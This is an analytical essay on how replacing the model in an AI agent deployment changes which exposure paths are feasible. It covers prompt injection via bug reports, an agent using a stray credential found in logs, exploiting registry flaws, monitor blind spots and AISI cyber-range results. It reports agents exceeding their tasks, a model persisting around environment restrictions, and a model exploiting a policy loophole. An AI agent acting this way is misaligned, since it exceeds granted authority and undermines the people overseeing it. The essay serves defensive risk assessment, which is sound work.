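# Reassessing an AI deployment when its model is replaced and its permissions and network rules stay the same

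## What a model swap leaves unchanged and what it changes

An AI agent is a language model that software has equipped to act on other systems. The model reads a task, picks a tool, such as a file reader or a web request, receives the result and picks again until it judges the task finished. Besides the model, a working agent includes the software that runs it, its tools and credentials, the data it can read, the network rules around it, and the safeguards that stop some of its requests or actions. Here, a *deployment* is the model and all these other parts together, serving a stated purpose. A *model swap* replaces the model in a deployment and leaves everything else unchanged.

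The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, often swaps the model on purpose because a newer one writes better code or costs less. The provider can also replace the model. A *snapshot* names one fixed model version, while an *alias* names whichever version the provider currently serves, so a deployer who relies on an alias can get a new model overnight. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on risk in agent systems, describes this case, in which a model that passed validation yesterday may run on materially different weights today, though nobody inside the organisation has changed anything.

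If security staff review the agent's access the day before a model swap and again the day after, both reviews will correctly give the same result because the permissions have not changed. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* describes such a review. Staff look for permissions that exceed the intended scope, compare granted permissions with logged activity to find unused ones, and receive an alert whenever someone edits a policy or a role. None of these checks covers the model, so the review will miss changes in the model's behavior. The new model may reach sensitive data by a route the old one tried without success, or try a route the old one did not. It may also resist a trick that worked on the old model, which would make the deployment safer.

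Waiting for the next review may not help. The AWS method treats the use of a permission as evidence that the agent needs it. If the new model starts using a permission that its predecessor never used, that permission is no longer a candidate for removal unless a human reviewer asks what the agent was doing with it.

### What the rules around an agent restrict

A software company might use an AI agent to maintain its code. The agent is allowed to read the code repository and the build logs, which record automated builds and tests. It can write to branches, the separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes. It can also post to a public issue tracker, where outsiders report bugs, and fetch packages from the company's internal registry of software libraries.

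Several mechanisms restrict it to that list. Identity and access management (IAM) sets which identity may perform which operation on which resource. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows it, and access control, the machinery that expresses and enforces the answer. For the code agent, an IAM rule might allow writing to a branch but refuse merging that branch into the released product. Network policy lets the agent's machine connect only to the registry and the tracker. Tools restrict the form of an action. For example, a tool for posting comments accepts a comment and an issue number, and can only post that comment.

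The *harness* is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and repeated turns. It determines how long the model can work and what information it has while working. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is a test of "the harness and the model working together". The same model can give quite different results in a harness that allows ten turns and in one that allows a thousand.

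All of these controls apply to an operation, a destination or a budget of turns. None of them governs how skillfully a model combines the operations they permit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes this gap to the design of classical access control, which evaluates each request in isolation. In its example, an agent reads a confidential document and then sends an external message. The agent has permission for both steps, and no rule forbids combining them.

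Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove part of this observation in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free or busy but not why. If two runs differ only in the confidential reason behind a busy slot, and the assistant offers different slots in each, its behaviour has leaked the reason. Neither run shows the violation by itself, because the policy restricts how behaviour may differ between runs. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore catch none of these violations, whichever model it watches and however it decides what to flag. To catch any, a monitor has to compare runs or accept false alarms. None of the six guardrail products that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

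The theorem covers only violations of this relational kind. When an agent reads a secret and then publishes it, the violation is visible within a single run, and a monitor that follows the whole sequence can in principle stop it. In a live test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent built on an open-weights model broke a consent rule through a combination of individually allowed steps in 22 of 60 runs, and a guard that considered the combination eliminated the failure. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, proposes rules on which tool may follow which. Permissions can therefore extend to sequences, but the useful sequences and the harmful ones are often the same. For example, a code agent that could never post publicly after reading private code could hardly answer a bug report.

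Pandey and colleagues also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 offline and found that it resisted every class of violation they tried. They say the agent is safe "because the model behaves, not because a monitor caught anything". The audit covered only one model, so it does not show that a successor would do worse. But a deployment whose safety depends on the model's behavior may not stay safe when that model is replaced.

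### Three exposure paths

An *exposure path* is a chain of steps from something the agent can access to a harm, such as private data leaving the organisation. A path is *feasible* for a model if the model's probability of completing it under stated conditions is above a stated threshold. The code agent has at least three relevant exposure paths.

In path A, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a bug report or a file in the repository, and the agent follows them and posts private text on the public tracker. Surapani and colleagues classify this technique, known as prompt injection, as an authorization bypass and a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. Here, the outsider cannot read the repository, but the agent can read it and post to the tracker. Path A's success depends largely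 on whether the model treats the planted text as instructions or as data.

For *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. In the scenario with instructions planted in repository files, the agent went beyond its task in 90% of runs. That figure is rough because it comes from only ten runs, and it doesn't show how another model would have behaved with the same tools.

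Path B starts from a credential that somebody left in a build log. The agent may read the log, and its network rules let it reach a service that accepts the credential. Nobody has told the model that the credential works there. If a model works this out and logs in, it gains access that no reviewer granted, and the service accepts the login because the credential is valid. Goel lists tokens in workflow logs among the routine ways agents come across secrets. A review of the agent's own identity would miss the extra access, which belongs to the identity behind the credential.

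Path C runs through the registry, from which the agent is allowed to fetch packages. If the registry software contains an undiscovered flaw, a sufficiently capable model could find it and use it to do things the registry's rules forbid. The written rules would then no longer describe what the agent can do, whereas in paths A and B every system enforces its rules as written.

Path C requires a far more capable model than the other two paths do, and until recently a reviewer could reasonably have set it aside. According to Gleb Tsipursky's FedScoop article *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a developer's claim about its own model, and the claimed ability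 depends on tools and access that a harness for code maintenance may not provide.

### Permission, ability, propensity and safeguards

The three paths fail or succeed for different reasons, so it helps to distinguish four properties of a deployment. *Permission* is what the configuration allows. *Ability* is what a model can do when it tries, with stated tools and budget. *Propensity* is how often it attempts an action without being asked. *Safeguards* are the refusal training, classifiers and filters that stop some requests or actions.

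Regulators already use a similar division. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, counts two models as similar only if their capabilities, propensities and affordances are materially alike. An affordance is roughly what a model's surroundings let it do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary of the code that providers must look at sources of risk beyond capabilities, and gives a tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity.

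Each property can change alone. If an administrator gives the code agent the right to merge its own branches, only permission has changed, and an access review will find it. Only ability has changed if the new model can work out which service a logged credential opens when a test instructs it to, the old model can't, and neither would try this in ordinary work. The words "when it tries" in the definition are important because testers who make too little effort will understate a model's ability. *Elicitation* is the effort they put into prompts, tools and budget to bring out the full ability.

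A model swap can change propensity alone. For example, two equally able models might meet the same refusal, and one reports it and stops while the other looks for a way round it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the company's earlier models simply stopped when they met a restriction of their environment, whereas a new model built for long tasks often kept trying. The new model also found weaknesses that the earlier ones had not managed to find, so the change was not purely one of propensity.

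A provider can change only the safeguards by tightening or loosening the filter in front of an unchanged model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* allows for versions of one model that may differ only in their safety mitigations or in the tools they can use. For the code agent, a stricter filter on planted instructions could close path A without changing the model's capabilities.

A model swap tends to change ability, propensity and safeguards together, while permissions stay the same. Goel describes an agent as four components, the model, the tools, the environment and the privileges, written (M, T, E, P). A swap changes only M. He attributes the danger mainly to P, when privileges exceed what the task requires. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, goes further and argues that authority replaces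 intelligence as the main security question as systems grow more capable.

This view has considerable merit. Removing access to the build logs closes path B for every model that will ever run in the deployment, without measuring any of them. But the agent can't repair a build without reading the logs, and it needs most of its other permissions for its work too. Even after the deployer cuts the agent's authority to what the job requires, whether the remaining authority is acceptable depends on which model holds it. Path C poses another problem for the authority view because it starts from a permission as modest as fetching a package.

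The old model's record can only partly show how the new one will behave. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, treat a new model as a change that needs its own risk assessment, and ask how much of that assessment can rest on existing logs. Their method runs the new model on the logged inputs up to the first step at which it acts differently. If it never does, the logged outcome still applies. Otherwise, the log doesn't show what would have happened next, and the deployer needs comparable cases, fresh runs from a saved state, or a worst-case bound. For example, if the old model read past the credential in the log and the new one tries it, the old model's clean record, even over a year, doesn't show how the service would respond. Zhao and colleagues add that an undeclared change to "a model behind a fixed name" makes the logs unrepresentative, which is the alias problem again.

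### Capability drift and its neighbours

A deployment's *authority envelope* is everything its configuration permits it to do. Its *capability envelope* is what testers have measured the model to do, attempt and resist in that deployment, with the uncertainty of each measurement. *Capability drift* is a change in the capability envelope while the authority envelope stays the same.

Other writers use "drift" differently. AWS uses it for permissions that accumulate over time. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a bill of materials for agents, uses "agentic authority drift" for risky configuration changes. IBM's *Agentic drift* is closer to the meaning here because it starts with a model update, but its example is an agent that gets worse at its intended work by starting to skip a required check when planning network connections.

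Loss of quality and capability drift call for different tests. Anthropic distinguishes regression evals, which check whether an agent still handles the tasks it used to and should pass nearly every time, from capability evals, which start with tasks the agent mostly fails. A new model can pass the code agent's whole regression suite and still have gained path B, because the suite covers only what the agent could already do. Sometimes the same result matters for both quality and capability. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. A quality team might be pleased with that result, but anyone relying on the policy to hold would want to know about it before the swap.

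The word "capability" is also ambiguous. In computer security, an older sense of the word, going back to Dennis and Van Horn, is an unforgeable token that grants access to a resource. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* uses it that way, while Goel uses it for access to tools. A reader familiar with either usage could mistake a "capability manifest" for a list of permissions. Such a list is closer to what Tsipursky, writing in FedScoop, calls an authority statement, which would cover credentials, network reach, data access, rights to execute code, and the actions an agent may take without approval.

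Neither "capability manifest" nor "capability envelope" is a standardised term, and authors use close variants of both. Here a *capability manifest* is a versioned record of the model in use, the evidence on its capability envelope, and the assumptions about the model on which the deployment's approval rests. For the code agent, one assumption might be that the model does not connect logged credentials with services it can reach. Most approvals leave such an assumption unwritten. If the manifest records it alongside the name of the model snapshot, whoever swaps the model can see that the supporting evidence came from the previous model.

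## Theory: how the set of feasible exposure paths depends on the model

An *attack graph* is a diagram of the steps that lead from what an attacker already has to what the attacker wants. Security teams drew them for ordinary networks long before anyone deployed AI agents, mainly to find which combinations of small weaknesses would expose an important machine. Attack graphs can also represent the code agent's exposure paths, but a graph drawn only from permissions has to be extended to include information about the model.

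### Steps that need several things at once

*SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack step by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the step can succeed, and its *postconditions*, the facts that the step makes true or false. In the most practical form of graph, each node is one such fact. If each node were instead a possible state of the whole system, a system with thirty yes-or-no facts would need more than a billion nodes.

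In path B, four facts hold from the start. The agent may read the build log, the log contains a credential, the network rules let the agent connect to a certain service, and that service accepts the credential. Reading the log adds a fifth fact, that the agent holds the credential. Logging in requires that the agent holds the credential, that it can connect to the service, and that the service accepts the credential. If all three hold, the agent gains whatever access the credential's owner has.

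To log in, the agent needs both a credential and a connection to the service. An ordinary graph can't represent this correctly, because an arrow between two nodes means that the first is enough to obtain the second. A *hyperedge* links a set of preconditions to a result that follows only if all of them hold, and a graph with such edges is a *hypergraph*. Adding artificial "and" nodes to an ordinary graph has the same effect.

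To find everything within reach, an analyst starts from the facts that hold, adds the result of every step whose preconditions are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the *closure* of the starting facts. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses closures to prove that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The proof needs two capabilities, u1 and u2, a forbidden result f, and one hyperedge, a step that requires both u1 and u2 and produces f. The closures of {u1} and {u2} are the sets themselves, but the closure of {u1, u2} is {u1, u2, f}. Two safe sets can't become unsafe together if every step has a single precondition, because anything within reach of the combined set is then within reach of one of the two.

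Spera mainly considers agents and software components that developers check separately and then combine, but the proof applies to any two sets and describes a model swap well. Let u1 be the code agent's permission to read the log and connect to the service, and let u2 be a model's ability to work out which service a credential opens. Access reviewers who examine u1 find no forbidden result, and neither do model testers who examine u2 on a machine with no real credentials. Both groups are right, but a deployment that combines u1 and u2 is still exposed.

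The underlying mathematics is old, as Spera acknowledges, and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. The preprint adds an estimate of how often agents' work involves joint preconditions. Spera found at least one joint precondition in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks. That figure depends partly on an automated labelling rule, and it covers ordinary dependencies between tools, not dangerous ones.

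Another theorem in the preprint states that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that a capability adds less to a large set than to a small one. Spera's own example contradicts this, because u2 adds only itself to an empty set but adds both itself and f to {u1}. When a model is replaced, the same new ability can therefore make more capabilities available in a deployment with many permissions than in one with few.

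### What permission-only tools compute

Commercial tools already compute closures over real permissions. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes one that the security company SpecterOps sells and has extended to Microsoft's agent platforms. In the company's example, a junior employee is allowed to use an agent that connects to other systems with the credentials of the colleague who built it, and that colleague has access to sensitive cloud resources. Each setting looks acceptable on its own configuration page. The tool combines them in a graph, which shows that the employee can reach the resources through the agent despite having no permission of their own.

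Such a tool computes *reachability*, which is whether some chain of permitted steps connects a starting point to a target. It could find path B if somebody had recorded that the credential was in the log, but it would draw the path identically for every model. Shamir treats the models an organisation's agents use as inventory information, from which defenders can't tell what an attacker can reach.

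That simplification is sensible when the attacker is a person. Defenders usually assume a competent attacker who will carry out any step the configuration allows, and they lose little by doing so. In path B, the agent itself takes the steps, with no outside attacker, and a model swap can change whether it is competent enough to complete them.

Reachability can greatly overstate what agents do. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied skills, packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. They looked for chains in which outside content that one skill reads could lead the agent to misuse another. As a baseline, they built a graph that linked any two skills whose data types matched, sampled 500 of its candidate chains, and tried each in three agent frameworks with the model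 GLM-5.1. Only 18.2% of the 1,500 tests succeeded.

Many of those failures occurred because the baseline graph included links that didn't exist, such as one through a file that the first skill writes but the agent never sees, and not because of the model's limits. Li and colleagues then added preconditions, requiring that the agent can see the first skill's output and can supply the second skill's input. With these and further checks, they obtained 612 chains, and 85.6% of the tests on these chains succeeded with the same model. The comparison is rough because the two groups of chains came from collections of different sizes, but it supports the point that a graph predicts an agent's behaviour better when it includes what the agent has to see and do.

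### Preconditions that belong to the model

Attack-graph software can treat facts about the model like any other preconditions. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) does this with MulVAL, an established program that derives an attack graph from a list of facts about a network and a list of if-then rules. Under one of ATAG's rules, an agent is open to planted instructions if it receives input from users, it runs on a certain model, a database lists that model as susceptible to a certain attack, and no filter cleans the input.

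The agent's model has its own entry in the list of facts, so a swap changes that entry and MulVAL can derive the new graph. The new graph may be incomplete, however, because a rule produces nothing without a matching record in the database of model weaknesses. No standard catalogue of these weaknesses existed, so Gandhi and colleagues had to start their own, which held 44 records on 37 model versions. If the deployer moved the code agent to a model that nobody had tested, path A would disappear from the graph, and the deployment would look safer only because data was missing. A cautious analyst would enter every untested weakness as present until a test showed otherwise.

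Gandhi and colleagues applied the method to a trip planner and an automatic email responder. Every agent in both ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they did not test replacing the model.

A yes-or-no entry is also too coarse for most facts about a model. A model may connect a credential with the right service on one run and overlook it on the next, so each step needs a probability. Let G be the permission graph, which stays fixed during a swap, and let M be the model. For a path of k steps, let p₁(M) be the probability that M completes the first step, p₂(M) the probability that it completes the second once it has completed the first, and so on. All of these probabilities assume a stated harness, tools, instructions and budget. The probability of completing the path is their product:

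P(path | M) = p₁(M) × p₂(M) × … × pₖ(M)

The *feasible set* F(M) contains every path in G for which this product exceeds a threshold t that the deployer has chosen:

F(M) = { paths in G with P(path | M) > t }

Replacing the model changes only the probabilities. An access review describes only G, so F(M) can gain or lose paths without the review showing it. Each probability depends on both the model's ability to take a step and its propensity to try. If a model could use a stray credential but almost never tries to, its probability for that step is low.

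The stated conditions matter as much as the model's name. Li and colleagues ran their 612 chains with three models in each of the three frameworks. In the OpenClaw framework, the chains succeeded more often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.3%) than with GPT-5.5 (51.1%). In OpenCode the order was reversed, with 68.0% for Sonnet and 96.9% for GPT-5.5. A deployer who tested both models in one of these frameworks but deployed in the other would have preferred the more exposed model.

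The same data suggest that a list of the old model's feasible paths poorly predicts the new model's. On average, 46.3% of the chains succeeded with all three models. If success with one model were unrelated to success with another, the expected average would be almost the same, about 48%. This figure comes from multiplying the three success rates in each framework and averaging the results. But Li and colleagues tried each chain at most twice per combination of model and framework, so some of the disagreement between models may be due to chance, and more tries might show more overlap.

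### Path B in numbers

The following probabilities for path B are invented, to show how the arithmetic works.

| Step | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the credential in the log as something it could use | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Works out which service accepts it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Logs in and reaches private data | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Whole path, per attempt | 0.001 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 1% per attempt, path B is outside F(M) for the old model but inside it for the new one. The probabilities of the three steps rose by factors of 20, 1.8 and 5, so the probability of the whole path rose by a factor of 180. A tester who looked only at the second step would have seen a modest improvement. Improvements across all steps have a larger effect on longer paths. If a new model doubles the probability of every step, a three-step path becomes eight times as likely and a ten-step path about a thousand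 times as likely.

Multiplying the steps' success probabilities gives the exact probability of the path only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Gandhi and colleagues multiply attack success rates from separate experiments, which treats the steps as independent. If the circumstances that help a model with one step also help it with the next, the true probability of the path is higher than the product of these rates.

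The code agent reads build logs every day, so it gets more than one chance. If p is the probability of success on a single attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2% for the old model and 98% for the new one. The old model would need 693 attempts to reach an even chance of succeeding at least once, and the new model would need four. A threshold therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts. If the deployer applies the 1% threshold to 20 attempts together, path B was feasible for the old model too.

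In practice, attempts in the same deployment are not independent, because they share circumstances. Suppose that the leaked credential still works in only one deployment out of five, and that the new model succeeds on 90% of attempts where it works and on none where it has expired. The average success rate is still 0.18 per attempt. But all twenty attempts fail in four deployments out of five, so the chance of at least one success in a randomly chosen deployment is about 20%, compared with 98% if attempts were independent.

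Any fixed obstacle, such as an expired credential, an unreachable service or a persistent blind spot in the model, makes failures cluster in the same deployments. The formula for independent attempts then overstates the chance of at least one success, because the chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, is convex in p. Its average over varied circumstances is therefore larger than its value at the average p.

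Learning between attempts has the opposite effect. Agents increasingly carry memory from one session to the next, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026), a framework for securing agents that manage computing infrastructure. If the code agent's notes record which services rejected the credential yesterday, today's attempt is more likely to succeed. A probability measured in sessions without memory would then be too low for later attempts. Similarly, an outsider who revises the planted text after each failure would make later attempts on path A more likely to succeed. The 98% is therefore an upper bound only if earlier attempts don't help later ones.

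### Why a more capable model can have fewer feasible paths

Raising every step probability can only add paths to F(M). But a generally more capable model doesn't raise every step probability, because some steps depend on the model making a mistake.

Suppose that on path A the old model follows planted instructions 30% of the time and, once it does, posts the private text successfully 90% of the time. The path then has a probability of 0.27. The new model is better at everything, including recognising that a bug report has no authority to give it orders, and it follows the planted instructions only 1% of the time. It would then almost always post the private text successfully, so the path's probability drops to about 0.01. With a threshold of 5% per attempt, F(M) contains only path A before the swap and only path B afterwards. A deployer who just counted feasible paths would find one each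 time and conclude that nothing had changed.

Refusals can also remove a path. Li and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped a run when they detected signs of danger, such as a request to contact an outside address. The refusals worked mainly when the suspicious text was plainly visible and were much less effective when it arrived indirectly through a chain of skills. A new model's refusals may therefore close the direct version of path A but leave open a version in which the planted text passes through another tool first.

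A model can also miss a path because it stops reading early. If the new model can repair a failed build from the last few lines of the log, it may never read the earlier lines that contain the credential. Greater skill at the intended task would then lower the probability of the first step in path B. A harder repair that requires the whole log could reopen the path, so a test that used only easy repairs would not detect it.

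Greater persistence can also close a path. Suppose the service locks an account after three failed logins. A model that tries the credential in many wrong ways may lock the account before it finds the right one, while a model that gave up after one try would have left the account open for a later attempt. Most attack-graph tools can't represent this, because they assume that an attacker never loses privileges. Podder and colleagues drop that assumption by letting a step make facts false as well as true. Deciding whether an attack path exists takes polynomial time under the usual assumption, which is manageable even for large networks. Without it, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

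### Changed permissions and changed models

The closest existing theory of how an agent comes to exceed what was approved concerns permissions. *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (Campbell, 2026) calls it *composition drift* when an agent's tools, data and authorities depart from what somebody approved. In the paper's example, an agent receives permission to create a temporary data store, then access to a second, sensitive data source, and later permission to delegate work to a helper agent. Reviewers approve each change for a good reason, but together the changes let the agent copy the sensitive source into a store that appears in no inventory and give the helper a credential to open it.

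Campbell's model has two stages. In the first, a monitor compares what the agent is running with what reviewers have approved and reports any difference. In the second, it computes the closure of everything approved, which Campbell calls its *reach*, and checks whether that reach stays within the organisation's policy. Alarmingly, the joint reach can violate the policy even if each change complied when reviewers approved it and the first stage finds no difference.

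A model swap would pass both stages. Campbell lists six dimensions in which an agent's composition can drift: tools, authority, data, policy, delegation and infrastructure. The list does not include the model, so after a swap the monitor would find the same components and compute the same reach. Adding the model as a seventh dimension would let the first stage detect the swap, but the second stage still could not determine what the new model can do with the approved permissions.

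Campbell deliberately avoids scores and thresholds, and asks only whether the agent can exercise any capability that violates the policy. This yes-or-no test suits permissions, which either exist or don't, better than it suits models. In the path B example, the old model could also complete the path, in one attempt in a thousand, so a strict version of the test would count path B as feasible for both models and show no change.

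Campbell's distinction between reach and *effective reach* does carry over. Effective reach is what remains after deny rules, network restrictions and other controls have taken effect, so adding a control can only shrink it. If a deployer counts the old model's refusals as a control, replacing the model can remove that control without anyone editing a policy. Campbell's paper has only worked scenarios and no experiment, so it shows how composition drift could occur but not how often it does.

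### Assuming that the agent is hostile

The most serious objection to F(M) is that a careful organisation shouldn't need it. If security staff design the controls on the assumption that the agent is already hostile, they have planned for the worst model that could run in the deployment. They count every path that the permissions allow as feasible from the start, so replacing the model doesn't change the set of feasible paths.

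Narasimha uses that assumption to build a framework for agents that operate Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run applications across large numbers of machines. Its first principle is that "the model is not a security boundary", and every control has to work even if an attacker chooses all the agent's tools and all the arguments it passes to them. In one example, an attacker plants a line in a log telling the agent to shut down an online shop's checkout by reducing its running copies to zero. The agent may change the number of copies, but a gateway between the agent and its tools rejects a request for zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, the Kubernetes server rejects the request under its own rule.

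The objection is correct for operations that a policy denies and the software actually blocks. In the arithmetic of F(M), such a control sets the probability of one step to zero, so the product is zero however capable the model is at the other steps. In path B, the deployer could have a tool strip credentials from the logs before the agent reads them, as Narasimha recommends. If the tool catches every credential, no model can complete path B, and the agent can still repair builds. A network rule that blocks the service would do the same.

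The argument is weaker where the enforcing software has flaws. Narasimha trusts the Kubernetes control software, the operating system kernel, the gateway, the policy engines and the identity provider, and lists undiscovered vulnerabilities in the isolation software and the policy engines among the remaining risks. Assuming that the agent is hostile specifies what it is trying to do, but not how skilled it is. A strong model may find a flaw in the gateway that a weak model under an attacker's control may have no chance of finding. Path C is a risk of this type, and it would also be missing from any graph drawn from the written rules, because those rules don't describe undiscovered flaws.

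The deployed model's own ability matters less when an attack begins outside, because the attacker can supply the skill. Someone who controls the agent through planted text could find the flaw with a better model elsewhere and have the agent follow instructions. The deployed model's ability still matters when an agent looks for a way round a restriction during its ordinary work, because no outsider is supplying the skill.

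The objection is harder to sustain for combinations of permitted operations. Narasimha recommends that no session should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and communication with the outside unless a human approves. The code agent combines all three whenever it reads a public bug report, looks through private code and posts a reply. An organisation that took the worst case seriously would have a person check every reply before it went out. Some organisations will do this. One that lets the agent post by itself has judged path A unlikely enough, based on the model it had at the time. Narasimha concedes that a policy "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise" and leaves such decisions to human reviewers.

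Those reviewers may also rely on what they know about the old model. An engineer who has spent a year approving the agent's code changes learns what its mistakes look like and checks for them. If the new model makes fewer and subtler mistakes, or if planted text leads it to write a harmful change that looks routine, the engineer may approve something the old model could not have written convincingly. Narasimha also expects approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests stop reading them closely. The chance that a reviewer misses a harmful change is therefore another step probability in the path that depends on the model.

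An approver can tell whether an approval depended on the model by asking whether they would have granted the same permissions to a skilled and hostile agent. If they would have, replacing the model gives no reason to revisit the approval, at least while the enforcing software works. Narasimha reports no measurements, so his paper can't show how many real deployments would pass this test. The code agent would pass on path B once a reliable tool strips credentials from its logs. It would fail on path A as long as it reads private code and posts to a public tracker without review.

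## Experiments on ability: different models in the same environment

An ideal experiment on a model swap would replace only the model in a working deployment and count how often each model completes the same exposure path. The closest published experiments compare models in simulated networks and on collections of vulnerable software. The testers tell every model to attack and usually switch off the filters that would stop it, so the results measure ability, not whether a model would attempt an attack in ordinary work.

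### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. Some of its tests use a *range*, a simulated network built for practising attacks. An AISI range called The Last Ones has four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence to take data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

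AISI builds its ranges with weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software and reused credentials. The test therefore requires some of the same skill as path B, in which the code agent works out what a stray credential gives access to.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original evaluation's harness as a standard agent loop with a common set of security tools. The harness condensed earlier material so that long runs could continue. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

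AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times. The database is at the end of the chain, so the number of completed attempts matters more to its owner than the six-step rise in the average.

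AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy of the model from later in its development. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the rise from three to six. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first checkpoint had never finished it. AISI concludes that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release. A deployer who had recorded only the name "Mythos Preview" could not have told which results applied.

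Later models did not improve uniformly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a statement from AISI that an early version of that model finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. But Mythos Preview was still the only model to have finished Cooling Tower by then. Mythos 5, a later model, had not finished it and on average completed fewer of its steps than Opus 5 did.

A deployer who screens a model only on short tasks can also expect too much of it in a long chain of steps. On a set of 70 separate security tasks, the open-weights model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder. In the long chain of The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic's cheaper line.

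AISI gave the oldest models, such as GPT-4o, at most 10 million tokens, so their results are not comparable with those of later models at full budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a larger budget would probably have raised its score. Nobody defends the network, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

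### Networks with stronger defences

AISI built a similar range, Doing Life, with basic defences: antivirus software on every host, no outdated protocols, and signed network traffic. No model had finished the range when Anthropic published the Opus 5 system card in July 2026. Opus 5 came closest, reaching step 22 of 23 on its best attempt, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Ordinary hardening took that summer's models from finishing most attempts to finishing none.

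In December 2026, AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, the company whose attack-path tool Shamir describes. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. The goal is administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached that goal in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had posted the best result of any model on The Last Ones, but that score did not predict its failure on Zero Energy or its successors' success.

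GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cybersecurity range in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Since AISI misjudged the next models so badly, a deployer is very unlikely to guess a new model's ability correctly from the old one's.

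The two successful models had the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If a harness stopped every session after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would still finish, but at most half of GPT-6 Astra's would. Replacing the older model with the newer one could therefore make a path feasible in a deployment with such a limit but change nothing in one without a time limit.

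The test conditions make it harder to say how any of the three models would fare against a real company. AISI ran automated protection on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded. AISI also turned off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions applied to GPT-5.6 Sol too, so they don't explain why it failed where the others succeeded.

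### Turning known flaws into exploits

Path C, in which the code agent misuses a flaw in the package registry, depends on the ability to exploit software flaws, which *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured directly. The benchmark contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives the vulnerable code and an input that triggers the flaw. It succeeds if it produces an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges and an automated judge agrees that the exploit uses the assigned flaw. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each vulnerability, with the provider's safety filters off.

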